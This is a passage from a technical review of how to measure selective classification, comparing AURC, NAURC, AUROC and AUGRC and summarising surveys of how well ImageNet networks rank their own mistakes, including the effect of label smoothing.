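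This kind of disagreement can occur only when the risk-coverage curves cross. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that, when two models are equally accurate, one has the better ROC curve throughout (AUROC is the area under this curve) exactly when it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. In the example, the second score has more mistakes among its top three predictions but fewer among its top eight, so the curves cross.

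Cattelan and Silva proposed NAURC instead of adopting AUROC because they wanted a measure that always moves with AURC. Several of the confidence scores they study have an adjustable setting, which a developer would naturally tune using the measure she plans to report. If she tunes for AUROC, she may pick a setting that makes AURC worse.

The choice of measure can affect how two confidence scores compare. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* compares two versions of one confidence score on ten sets of test questions. One version had the better PRR on all ten sets and the better NAURC on seven, with two ties and one loss by 0.01. The differences in AUROC were small, and each version did better on some of the sets.

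### Can a classifier improve its AUROC by getting worse?

Ding and colleagues had a more basic objection to AUROC, which is that it can improve when a classifier makes more mistakes. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, then relabelled its least confident correct predictions as mistakes, leaving every confidence score unchanged. With 300 of the 10,000 predictions relabelled, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common measure, rose from 0.43 to 0.92. AURC got worse, rising from 0.0044 to 0.0061.

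In classifier A, for example, the prediction at rank 10 is correct but ranks below both mistakes, so it belongs to two misordered pairs. Changing it to a mistake removes those pairs and adds none, because it ranks below all seven remaining correct predictions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.112 | 0.088 |
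| NAURC (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.143 | 0.153 |

Ding and colleagues wrote that E-AURC has the same fault as AUROC, and the table supports this. They concluded that such measures could encourage researchers to reduce accuracy when designing new confidence methods, and that AURC is the only reliable choice when the classifiers differ. NAURC, which was introduced later, has the same fault.

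One of Galil and colleagues' three arguments in reply was that it is unrealistic for a network to change its prediction and keep exactly the same confidence. This is a fair point about large changes, but it is weaker for the predictions in question. When a network's confidence is low, its two largest logits are often close, and a small change can swap their order while barely moving the maximum softmax probability. A more convincing reason to doubt that real networks behave this way is that small changes would also correct some wrong predictions.

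They also argued that the damaged classifier is better in one respect. If we keep relabelling until AUROC reaches 1, every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, as in the 40% accurate stock-market model, and a user could get error-free answers by setting the right threshold. This argument seems wrong for selective classification. To bring classifier A to an AUROC of 1, we would have to turn every correct answer below rank 4 into a mistake. The user could then accept the top three predictions without an error, but she could have done the same with the original classifier, whose top three predictions are identical. She gains only the knowledge that everything she rejects is wrong. At every coverage, the original makes no more mistakes than the damaged version.

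Their third argument is empirical and much stronger. Across the 523 ImageNet networks they tested, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the network with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. Real networks evidently don't get high AUROCs just by being inaccurate.

Ding and colleagues are right that AUROC alone isn't enough to decide which of two classifiers to deploy, and neither is NAURC. Both are still useful for describing how well a score ranks a given set of predictions. Evaluating training methods that change both the predictions and the confidence scores requires more care, because AUROC could then rise as a result of new mistakes on the hardest images. Reporting accuracy alongside AUROC would reveal this.

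### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues deliberately kept accuracy in their measure. They wanted a single number for the whole system, like AURC, that combines accuracy and ranking differently.

Their objection is to averaging selective risk. Selective risk is the right quantity for a patient whose scan the system has already accepted, since she wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. Someone evaluating the system over all thresholds has not yet accepted or rejected anything. For that purpose, Traub and colleagues argue, we should ask how likely a new scan is to get a wrong answer that the system lets through. They call this the generalised risk:

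$$\text{generalised risk} = \frac{\text{accepted mistakes}}{\text{all inputs}} = \text{selective risk} \times \text{coverage}$$

Selective risk and generalised risk differ most at low coverage. Classifier A's fourth prediction is a mistake, and accepting it raises selective risk from 0 to 25% but generalised risk only to 10%. Generalised risk never falls as coverage grows, because accepting more predictions can't remove a mistake. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage.

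A mistake at confidence percentile $G$ counts from the coverage at which the system first accepts it, $1-G$, up to full coverage. It always counts by the same amount, so its weight is just $G$. In AURC, the weight is $-\ln(1-G)$, which grows without limit near the top of the ranking. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a mistake at rank 500 adds as much to AUGRC as about ten mistakes at rank 45,000, compared with about 44 in AURC. (AUGRC is in fact the quantity that Franc and colleagues had used as a stand-in for AURC.)

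For ten images, a mistake at rank $j$ adds $(11-j)/100$ to the AUGRC. Classifier A's mistakes add 0.07 and 0.03, for a total of 0.10, and B's add 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, for a total of 0.07.

#### The link to accuracy and AUROC

Traub and colleagues proved that, with $a$ for accuracy,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For classifier A the formula gives 0.4375 × 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.09, and for B it gives 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055. Both are slightly below the values above, which are plain averages, because the formula matches the trapezoid rule starting from zero risk at zero coverage. The plain average is larger by $r/2n$, which matters for ten images but is negligible for 50,000.

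The formula has a simple reading. Draw two predictions at random and look at the more confident one. AUGRC is half the probability that it is wrong. This happens if both predictions are wrong, with probability $(1-a)^2$, or if one is wrong and outranks a correct one, with probability $2a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC})$. (The paper gives the same two cases but leaves out the half.)

The formula also answers a question that NAURC raised. Suppose that we rescale AUGRC just as Cattelan and Silva rescaled AURC, so that perfect ranking gives 0 and random ranking gives 1. Perfect ranking has an AUGRC of $(1-a)^2/2$ and random ranking has $(1-a)/2$, so the difference between them is $a(1-a)/2$. Dividing by it leaves

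$$\frac{(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)}{a(1-a)/2} = 2\,(1-\text{AUROC})$$

Accuracy cancels completely, but not in AURC, because AURC's logarithmic weights make the penalty for a misordered pair depend on where in the ranking it occurs.

AUGRC and AUROC therefore always agree on which of two confidence scores is better for the same classifier. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which applies selective prediction to rare diseases, confirmed the formula on its own results to within 0.00001. For this reason, it did not count AUGRC as independent support for its AUROC comparisons. When a paper compares confidence scores on one classifier, the five measures give only two separate results, one from AURC, E-AURC and NAURC, and the other from AUROC and AUGRC.

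#### Five requirements

Traub and colleagues justified AUGRC with five requirements for any measure that covers all thresholds. By their assessment, AUGRC meets all of them.

| Requirement | Meaning | Measures they fault |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | It depends on both accuracy and ranking | AUROC |
| Monotonicity | It improves if accuracy or ranking improves while the other stays the same | AURC, E-AURC, NAURC, AUROC |
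| Interpretable ranking | Its ranking part reflects how many swaps would put the predictions in the best order | AURC, E-AURC, NAURC |
| Any confidence score | It doesn't require scores that are probabilities | None of these |
| Any error function | It can use losses other than right or wrong | AUROC, E-AURC |

The case against AURC rests on monotonicity and interpretable ranking, and these are less independent than they look. Counting swaps is what AUROC does. Once "ranking" means AUROC, AURC fails the monotonicity test, as moving A's mistakes to ranks 3 and 10 showed: accuracy stayed the same, AUROC improved and AURC got worse. But if we measure ranking by NAURC instead, AURC passes for any ranking that is no worse than random. It can be written as

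$$\text{AURC} = \text{NAURC} \cdot r + (1-\text{NAURC}) \cdot \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}$$

and this falls whenever the error rate or NAURC falls and the other stays put. The real disagreement is about how heavily to penalise confident mistakes, and no formal requirement can settle that.

AUGRC also doesn't solve the problem of comparing classifiers with very different accuracies. For the two stock-market models, it is 0.025 for the 95% accurate one and 0.18 for the 40% accurate one, a ratio of about seven. The ratio for AURC is less than five, so any objection that AURC favours the more accurate model too heavily applies even more strongly to AUGRC.

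#### How much the choice changes results

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence-scoring methods on six datasets by AURC and by AUGRC, averaging over 500 resampled versions of each test set. The top three methods differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, one method, which trains a network to assign some probability to abstaining when it is unsure, ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC.

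Some of the other changes in rank reflect only small differences in score. On the BREEDS dataset, the methods in fourth and seventh place had AUGRCs of 0.00686 and 0.00689, so a tiny change in score can move a method several places.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) decided against using AUGRC as a headline measure because it gives less weight than AURC to errors at low coverage. The paper also noted that two classifiers with equal AUROCs can make very different numbers of highly confident mistakes. In its experiments, the rankings by AUGRC and E-AURC had a rank correlation of 0.91. This suggests that the choice between them often matters little, though the two measures could still disagree on which method ranks first.

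Other recent work uses more than one measure. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses PRR to evaluate the ranking and AUGRC to evaluate the system as a whole. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC. The study's main policy used a confidence score based on disagreement among five networks, but two simpler scores did better on both measures. None of the three scores was best for every clinical outcome.

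### Mistakes that differ in cost

All five measures, in their usual form, are computed from a list of right and wrong answers in order of confidence. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models whose errors differ in severity, proves that no measure computed from such a list can distinguish a system that makes minor mistakes from one that makes serious mistakes at the same ranks. It also constructs pairs of systems in which the one with the better AURC is worse once severity is taken into account.

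AURC and AUGRC can partly account for some mistakes being worse than others by replacing the 0/1 loss with one that reflects how serious each mistake is. AUROC can't, because it only distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones. The issue rarely comes up in ImageNet papers, which almost always count every mistake equally.

| Measure | A | B | What it rewards | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
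| AURC (lower is better) | 0.143 | 0.079 | High accuracy, and few mistakes among the most confident predictions | A gain may come from accuracy alone |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.112 | 0.014 | An AURC close to the best possible for that error rate | Random ranking scores differently at each error rate |
| NAURC (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.06 | An AURC close to the best possible, relative to random ranking | Accuracy still affects values between 0 and 1 |
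| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.95 | Correct answers above mistakes, with all pairs equal | New mistakes at low confidence can raise it |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | High accuracy, and correct answers above mistakes | Accuracy can outweigh ranking even more than in AURC |

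## What surveys of ImageNet classifiers found

Galil and colleagues measured how well 523 ImageNet networks rank their own mistakes. They downloaded all the networks pretrained from two public libraries, timm and torchvision, and used the MSP as the confidence score except in one test of an alternative.

AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. If we draw one correct and one wrong prediction at random, the median network gives the wrong one higher confidence about 15% of the time, compared with 12% for the best network and 23% for the worst.

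All 523 networks had an AUROC above the range of 0.6 to 0.75 that Galil and colleagues took from studies of human confidence. They call such comparisons somewhat unfair, because AUROC is very sensitive to the task. In their own results, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was between 0.92 and 0.94, higher than for any network on ImageNet. A test that mixes very easy questions with very hard ones makes it easy to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, and the human studies used different tests from ImageNet. Galil and colleagues cite a fairer comparison, in which people and algorithms did the same task and the algorithms ranked their answers far better than even the best group of people.

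### A more accurate network that can't reach 95%

EfficientNet-V2-XL has the lowest AUROC of the 523 classifiers. ViT-B/32-SAM can reach 95% accuracy by abstaining on some images, which EfficientNet-V2-XL can't do. ViT-B/32-SAM is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches (here 32 pixels wide) and processes them as a sequence. Its developers trained it with an optimiser called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

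Cattelan and Silva measured an accuracy of 85.6% for EfficientNet-V2-XL and 73.7% for ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet-V2-XL also has the lower AURC, 0.070 against 0.076. But ViT-B/32-SAM's selective risk is below 5% at every coverage under 50%, so it is the better choice for anyone who can abstain on at least half of the images.

These figures also show that the transformer loses on AURC at coverages above 50%, where its risk climbs to 26%. A user who needs 95% accuracy would not run it in that range, yet the range contributes at least two thirds of its AURC. At lower coverages its risk is under 5%, which adds at most 0.025 to the area.

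The best vision transformers combine high accuracy with good ranking. One of them reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% accuracy at 80% coverage. On all 50,000 validation images, 47% coverage would mean answering about 23,500 and getting about 235 of those wrong. No other type of network could cover more than 30% of the images at 99% accuracy.

### How risk can rise as coverage falls

At low coverage, the selective risk of EfficientNet-V2-XL goes up when the threshold becomes stricter. This happens whenever the predictions that a stricter threshold discards have a lower error rate than those it keeps. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a network's most confident predictions on 50,000 images look like this:

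| Confidence rank | Predictions | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 8% |
| 5,001 to 15,000 | 10,000 | 350 | 3.5% |
| Both together | 15,000 | 750 | 5% |

At 30% coverage the selective risk is 5%. Cutting coverage to 10% discards the better slice and leaves a risk of 8%.

Such a network can still have a respectable AUROC. If its overall error rate is 14.4%, like that of EfficientNet-V2-XL, it makes 7,200 mistakes, and only 750 of them are in the table. The other 6,450 are among the 35,000 less confident predictions, where the error rate is 18%. The confidence score is useful for most of the ranking and fails only near the top, where a user with a strict accuracy target has to operate. A score that ordered images by their true chance of a correct answer, as Chow's rule requires, could produce this shape only through sampling noise.

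### Ranking scores for 84 networks

Cattelan and Silva measured NAURC and AURC for 84 networks. They took all of torchvision's ImageNet classifiers and added some from timm, particularly ones that Galil and colleagues had highlighted. For each network they averaged over ten random test sets of 45,000 validation images. These are some of the results with the MSP as the confidence score, before any repair:

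| Network | Accuracy | NAURC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16-384 | 87.1% | 0.147 | 0.026 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.440 | 0.070 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.4% | 0.297 | 0.055 |
| RegNet-Y-8GF | 82.8% | 0.234 | 0.052 |
| ResNeXt-101-32x8d | 82.8% | 0.420 | 0.081 |
| VGG19-bn | 74.2% | 0.184 | 0.077 |
| ViT-B/32-SAM | 73.7% | 0.169 | 0.076 |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 0.184 | 0.089 |

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* introduced VGG16 in 2014. VGG16 makes about twice as many mistakes as EfficientNet-V2-XL but ranks them far better, as measured by NAURC. Differences in accuracy can affect NAURC, but VGG16 also has the higher AUROC, at 0.866 compared with 0.773 for EfficientNet-V2-XL.

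Even so, EfficientNet-V2-XL has the lower AURC. We can see why by splitting AURC into its value under perfect ranking and the part due to imperfect ranking, which is NAURC times the gap between random and perfect ranking:

- **EfficientNet-V2-XL:** $0.011 + 0.440 \times 0.133 = 0.070$
- **VGG16:** $0.045 + 0.184 \times 0.239 = 0.089$

Even the best possible confidence score would remove only half of VGG16's AURC at its error rate. The unavoidable part is much smaller for EfficientNet-V2-XL, so its NAURC could rise to 0.58 before the two networks had equal AURCs. Someone who looked only at AURC would not notice that EfficientNet-V2-XL ranks its errors poorly. With VGG16's NAURC, it would have an AURC of 0.036, about half its actual value.

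Sometimes a model ranks its errors so poorly that it loses the benefit of higher accuracy. ResNeXt-101-32x8d is 8.6 percentage points more accurate than VGG19-bn, yet it has the higher AURC. RegNet-Y-8GF and ResNeXt-101-32x8d have the same accuracy to two decimal places (82.83%), but ResNeXt's AURC is 56% higher. Because their accuracies match, this difference comes entirely from ranking.

### Which training methods help

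EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM differ in architecture, size, optimiser and training data, so comparing them can't show why one ranks better. To isolate the effect of a training method, Galil and colleagues looked for pairs of networks with the same architecture and training regime, except that only one used the method.

They compared four groups of methods this way:

- knowledge distillation, in which developers train one network (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher)
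- adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network
- pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories
- weakly or semi-supervised training, which adds images with noisy labels or none.

Distillation almost always improved AUROC. Of the four methods, it had the largest median improvement in AUROC and improved calibration the most. Students improved even when the teacher was much worse than they were at both ranking and calibration, which doesn't fit the explanation that students copy the confidence of a good teacher. In one set of pairs, the student was a pruned network, with some of its weights removed, and the teacher was the original network. The pruned networks outperformed their teachers, though generally on only one of the two measures. Pruning without distillation brought no improvement. Galil and colleagues list the reason distillation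 helps as an open question.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k had little effect. Across all the pairs, it slightly improved calibration and made AUROC worse. In eight pairs of vision transformers from one developer, it raised AUROC by 0.16 points on a scale of 0 to 100, so the overall decline must come from the other pairs, which were EfficientNet-V2 networks and ResMLPs (a design without convolutions or attention). The effect of a method evidently depends on the network.

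The matched pairs are the survey's best evidence about causes, but they are not a controlled experiment. Pairs exist only where developers happened to publish both versions, and the number of pairs differs between methods. The two networks in a pair also make different predictions. If distillation changes which images a network gets wrong, AUROC can change without any improvement in how the network estimates its confidence.

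Galil and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, the more elaborate score that Geifman and El-Yaniv had compared with the MSP. They ran each image through the network 30 times with dropout (randomly switching off units, normally done only in training) and averaged the softmax outputs. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of this average, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. AUROC fell by 0.007 to 0.023 for all 11 networks they tried, and accuracy barely changed.

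This agrees with Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier result for ImageNet, but it doesn't show that dropout itself caused the decline, because the test also replaced the MSP with entropy. Cattelan and Silva tried entropy without dropout, and it was worse than the MSP for VGG16 (a NAURC of 0.197 versus 0.184) and much worse for EfficientNet-V2-XL (0.597 versus 0.440). Some of the decline under Monte Carlo dropout may therefore come from entropy alone.

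### Why only some vision transformers rank well

*Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), the first version of the survey, examined 484 networks and concluded that the vision transformer was by far the best architecture for uncertainty estimation. The published version, which covers 523 networks, concludes more narrowly that vision transformers outperform all other models on ranking and calibration only with some training regimes.

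The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference. ViT-B/32-SAM and its relatives had no pretraining and still rank very well. Plex L, a large modified vision transformer, was pretrained on four billion images and designed partly for reliable uncertainty. Its AUROC is 0.877, and eighteen ordinary vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k do better, including two small ones with 22 and 36 million parameters.

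Galil and colleagues compared seven training regimes setting by setting. Three of them produce networks that are very good at ranking: the original ViT regime, a later one by Steiner and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues' regime with the SAM optimiser. The other four are torchvision's recipe and three versions of DeiT, a family of training recipes for vision transformers.

| Regime | Ranks very well | Pretraining | Batch size | Warm-up epochs | Dropout | CutMix |
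|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | Yes | ImageNet-21k | 4,096 | 3.4 | Yes | No |
| Steiner | Yes | ImageNet-21k | 4,096 | 3.4 | Yes | No |
| Chen (SAM) | Yes | None | 4,096 | 3.4 | Yes | No |
| DeiT | No | None | 1,024 | 5 | No | Yes |
| DeiT3 | No | None | 2,048 | 5 | No | Yes |
| DeiT3, pretrained | No | ImageNet-21k | 2,048 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Torchvision | No | None | 512 | 30 | No | Yes |

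They concluded that the only remaining possible cause was batch size, the number of images the network processes before each weight update. They doubted that doubling it from 2,048 to 4,096 could have such a large effect and called the explanation elusive.

Their table shows three other differences between the regimes that might explain the results. The length of the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its full value, separates the two groups just as cleanly. So does dropout during training, which only the successful regimes used. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another and mixes the two labels to match, was used only in the other four. Galil and colleagues dismissed advanced augmentations (heavy alterations of the training images) because two of the successful regimes didn't use them. This rules out augmentation as the source of good ranking, but some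 kinds of augmentation could still cause bad ranking.

Seven regimes are too few to decide between these candidates. The comparison covers more than twenty settings, so a few could separate three of the regimes from the other four by coincidence. Deciding between the candidates would require an experiment that changes one setting at a time.

### Accuracy and ranking within each family

The correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.03 overall, but it is strong within many families of related networks, positive in some and negative in others.

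Galil and colleagues report rank correlations for the 43 families with at least ten networks. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC is positive in 24 families, negative in 18 and zero in one. In both columns, a positive number means that the more accurate networks in a family tend to do better.

| Family | Networks | Accuracy and ranking | Accuracy and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 | −0.29 |
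| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| ViT, successful regimes | 31 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 | 0.89 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| ViT, other regimes | 26 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| SE-ResNet | 18 | −0.46 | −0.02 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Inception | 13 | −0.29 | 0.09 |
| RegNetY | 12 | −0.03 | −0.98 |
| RegNetX | 12 | 0.20 | −0.96 |
| CaiT, distilled | 10 | 0.44 | −0.87 |
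| DLA | 10 | 0.64 | −0.90 |
| MobileNetV3 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

Even if accuracy and ranking were unrelated in a family of $n$ networks, their correlation would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. For the 50 EfficientNets the standard deviation is 0.14, so their correlation of −0.16 is no evidence of a relationship. Several of the smaller families have only four members, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58, so their correlations also mean very little. The change of sign between families is not due to chance, though, because the correlations for the successful ViTs and the distilled XCiTs are more than three standard deviations above zero, and the correlation for the ordinary XCiTs is more than three below.

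The most informative family is the XCiTs, another type of transformer, which include two groups of 28 networks that differ mainly in whether they were distilled. The more accurate networks tend to rank their mistakes worse in the group trained without distillation and better in the distilled group. Accuracy and ranking are positively correlated in all six distilled families in the survey. This suggests that the training recipe can determine whether accuracy and ranking improve together, even when the architecture stays the same.

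The table also shows that the more accurate EfficientNet-V2 networks generally have worse rankings (−0.70), as do the larger ones (−0.63). EfficientNet-V2-XL's poor score therefore looks like part of this trend rather than a fault in one downloaded network.

These correlations don't establish causes. The 523 networks are the ones developers chose to publish, and developers rarely change only a network's size. A larger version often comes with higher-resolution images, stronger augmentation or more pretraining, any of which could affect the ranking. The networks also aren't independent, since members of a family usually share code and most of a training recipe. A library with a different mix of families could easily have given an overall correlation well above or below 0.03. The survey does show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee good ranking, because it includes many networks with high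 accuracy and poor ranking.

### Newer networks

The networks in both surveys were public by 2023. Later work covers newer designs, but on a much smaller scale.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tests nine ImageNet networks, including DINOv2, which learns its image features without labels. It combines the MSP with a second score that measures how typical an image's internal features are of the predicted class. The second score helped more when a network's MSP ranked its mistakes less well, so the quality of the ranking still varies among these networks. Two of the networks were fine-tuned versions of the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and their MSPs also differed in quality. The second score raised AUROC by 0.42 percentage points for one and 0.08 for the other. This is further evidence that architecture alone does not determine the ranking.

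*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared the calibration of three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with that of three older ones. The newer networks were more accurate but less well calibrated, because their confidence was too low. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. Poor calibration doesn't imply poor ranking, and Hekler and colleagues did not set out to measure ranking, but ConvNeXt seems to have both problems. All four ConvNeXt networks that Cattelan and Silva tested had a NAURC between 0.28 and 0.31, well above VGG16's 0.184.

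The findings for vision-language models are less clear. CLIP, the best known of them, was trained to match images with captions. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a text description of each category and applies a softmax to the similarities, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. Among the nine CLIP models that Galil and colleagues tested this way, a more accurate model always had a higher AUROC (a correlation of 1.0). For their size, the CLIP models also tended to be better calibrated than all the others except the successful ViTs. *Know When to Abstain* covers an EVA network and a newer CLIP model, but two networks are too few to show whether accuracy and the ranking of errors are correlated.

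This newer work supports the central finding that networks differ in how well the MSP ranks their mistakes. It is unknown whether the family-by-family pattern also persists, because testing that would take many related networks of each new type, comparable to the families in the 2023 survey.

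## How training for accuracy can damage the ranking

Developers mostly choose training recipes for ImageNet networks by top-1 accuracy. They keep a technique that raises accuracy by half a point, even if it also changes the logits in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. The most closely studied of these techniques is label smoothing. Xia, Laurent and colleagues point out in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) that it is so common on ImageNet that some papers use it without mentioning it.

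### Label smoothing

In ordinary training, the target for each image is a probability of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of that probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. The target for class $k$, when the label is $y$, becomes

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the labelled class gets 0.9001 and each of the others gets 0.0001. The loss compares these targets with the network's softmax outputs $p_k$:

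$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k \ln p_k$$

When $\alpha = 0$, the loss is the ordinary negative log-likelihood. Training with smoothed targets makes the logits less extreme on the training images, which reduces overfitting and often improves accuracy a little.

Label smoothing would not change the ranking if the network fitted the smoothed targets perfectly. If $q$ is the true probability that a prediction is right, the network's confidence would be $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha/K$. A true 99% would come out as 89.1% and a true 50% as 45.0%. Every confidence score would fall, but their order would stay the same, and so would the risk-coverage curve. Any damage must therefore come from images that the network has not fitted well.

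### An uneven push on the largest logit

Xia and colleagues looked for the damage in the gradients, the quantities that determine how each training step changes the logits. For this loss, the gradient on logit $k$ is simply the network's output minus its target. Averaged over the labels that an image might have, with true probabilities $q_k$, it is

$$\text{plain: } p_k - q_k, \qquad \text{smoothed: } p_k - (1-\alpha)q_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

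Subtracting the plain gradient from the smoothed one leaves $\alpha q_k - \alpha/K$, which is what smoothing adds. For the largest logit, $q_k$ is the probability that the prediction is right, or $1 - P_{\text{error}}$, so the extra gradient is

$$\alpha\,(1-P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Training moves a logit against its gradient, so a positive value pushes the logit down. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $K = 1000$, the extra push is 0.0899 when the prediction is 90% likely to be right and only 0.0299 when it is 30% likely to be right. Smoothing thus holds down the network's good predictions more than its bad ones. (The $\alpha/K$ term is the same for all logits, and the softmax ignores a constant added to all of them.)

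Suppose that the network currently gives two photographs the same MSP, 0.8, although its prediction is far more likely to be right for one of them:

| | Chance of being right | Plain training moves the largest logit | Smoothed training moves it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 90% | up by 0.1000 | up by 0.0101 | 0.0899 |
| Photograph B | 30% | down by 0.5000 | down by 0.5299 | 0.0299 |

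Both kinds of training push the two logits apart in the right direction. The difference between their moves is 0.60 in plain training and 0.54 with smoothing, so smoothing weakens the push by a tenth, which is the value of $\alpha$. This explains why smoothing should damage the ranking and why a larger $\alpha$ should damage it more. It doesn't predict the size of the damage, which depends on how far the network remains from a perfect fit when training ends.

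Real training images have one label each. If the network's prediction matches the label, smoothing adds a downward push of 0.0999 to the largest logit. If the prediction is wrong, smoothing adds an upward push of 0.0001 to the largest logit and a downward push of 0.0999 to the correct class's logit. That downward push makes it harder for training to reduce the network's confidence in its mistake.

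Xia and colleagues looked for signs of this uneven push in trained networks. Among validation images with the same MSP, a ResNet-50 trained with smoothing had larger top logits on its mistakes than on its correct answers. A ResNet-50 trained without smoothing showed little difference. The pattern was less clear overall in a vision transformer and a segmentation network, but it was visible at high MSP. These results are good evidence for the uneven push but not direct evidence that it causes the bad ranking, because they compare only images with equal MSPs. They do show that the logits of smoothed networks contain information about mistakes that is missing from the MSP, and some methods of repairing the confidence score can use that information.

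### Training runs that differ only in smoothing

The experiments are stronger evidence than the gradients. Xia and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer ViT-S/16 on ImageNet from scratch, changing only $\alpha$ between runs. They altered the images only by random cropping and flipping. They avoided mixup and CutMix, which blend images, because both also change the labels. They evaluated the networks on 40,000 of the 50,000 validation images.

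At high coverage, the smoothed networks had slightly lower selective risk than the plain ones, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have seen an improvement. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon became worse than the plain ones, and they worsened faster with a larger $\alpha$. Someone who required an error rate of 1% would get almost no coverage from any of the smoothed networks.

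Changing the confidence score to entropy or another function of the softmax outputs didn't help, because smoothing damaged those scores in much the same way.

To test whether the damage is worst where the fit is poor, Xia and colleagues added 50,889 images from ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same 1,000 categories. None of the networks had trained on drawings. The table shows what each network accepted when it answered only on the 9,088 images, 10% of the combined set, where it was most confident.

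| Network | $\alpha$ | Photographs accepted | Mistakes on them | Sketches accepted | Mistakes on them | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 7,940 | 94 | 1,148 | 74 | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 | 1,666 | 296 | 5.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 | 2,280 | 549 | 8.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 | 2,362 | 647 | 10.0% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0 | 8,529 | 90 | 559 | 35 | 1.4% |
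| ViT-S/16 | 0.1 | 8,229 | 158 | 859 | 102 | 2.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.2 | 7,927 | 196 | 1,161 | 161 | 3.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.3 | 7,618 | 254 | 1,470 | 294 | 6.0% |

Raising smoothing from zero to $\alpha = 0.3$ multiplied the ResNet-50's accepted mistakes by 2.7 on photographs and by 8.7 on sketches. The smoothed network accepted about twice as many sketches, and the error rate among accepted sketches rose from 6.4% to 27.4%. We would expect this from the gradient argument, according to which the damage occurs on images that the network fits badly.

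The effect also appears at low coverage on the photographs alone. The plain ResNet-50 accepted about 20% of the ImageNet images and got 1.2% of them wrong. The one trained with $\alpha = 0.1$, a common setting, accepted slightly fewer and got 2.3% wrong.

The effect also appears outside ImageNet. In a street scene, where the networks label every pixel, a smoothed network and a plain one both labelled an area of pavement as road, but the smoothed network was very confident and the plain one much less so. Smoothing also worsened AURC for small networks that classified film reviews, bank customers and online shoppers. The effect was weaker for the customers and shoppers, perhaps because such simple data are easier to fit, but those networks made too few mistakes to give precise curves.

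Using a negative $\alpha$ to reverse smoothing's effect on the ranking would put the targets outside the range from 0 to 1, where no softmax output can reach them, so the loss would have no minimum. Xia and colleagues tried published code for negative smoothing but couldn't get training runs stable enough to use.

### Underconfident and overconfident at once

Across 84 networks, Cattelan and Silva found that the more often a network gave images an MSP above 0.999, the better it tended to rank its mistakes. They had expected networks with bad rankings to be overconfident, since a well-known explanation for overconfidence is that logits grow during training. But EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had the worst NAURC of the 84, was underconfident, meaning its answers were right more often than its probabilities implied.

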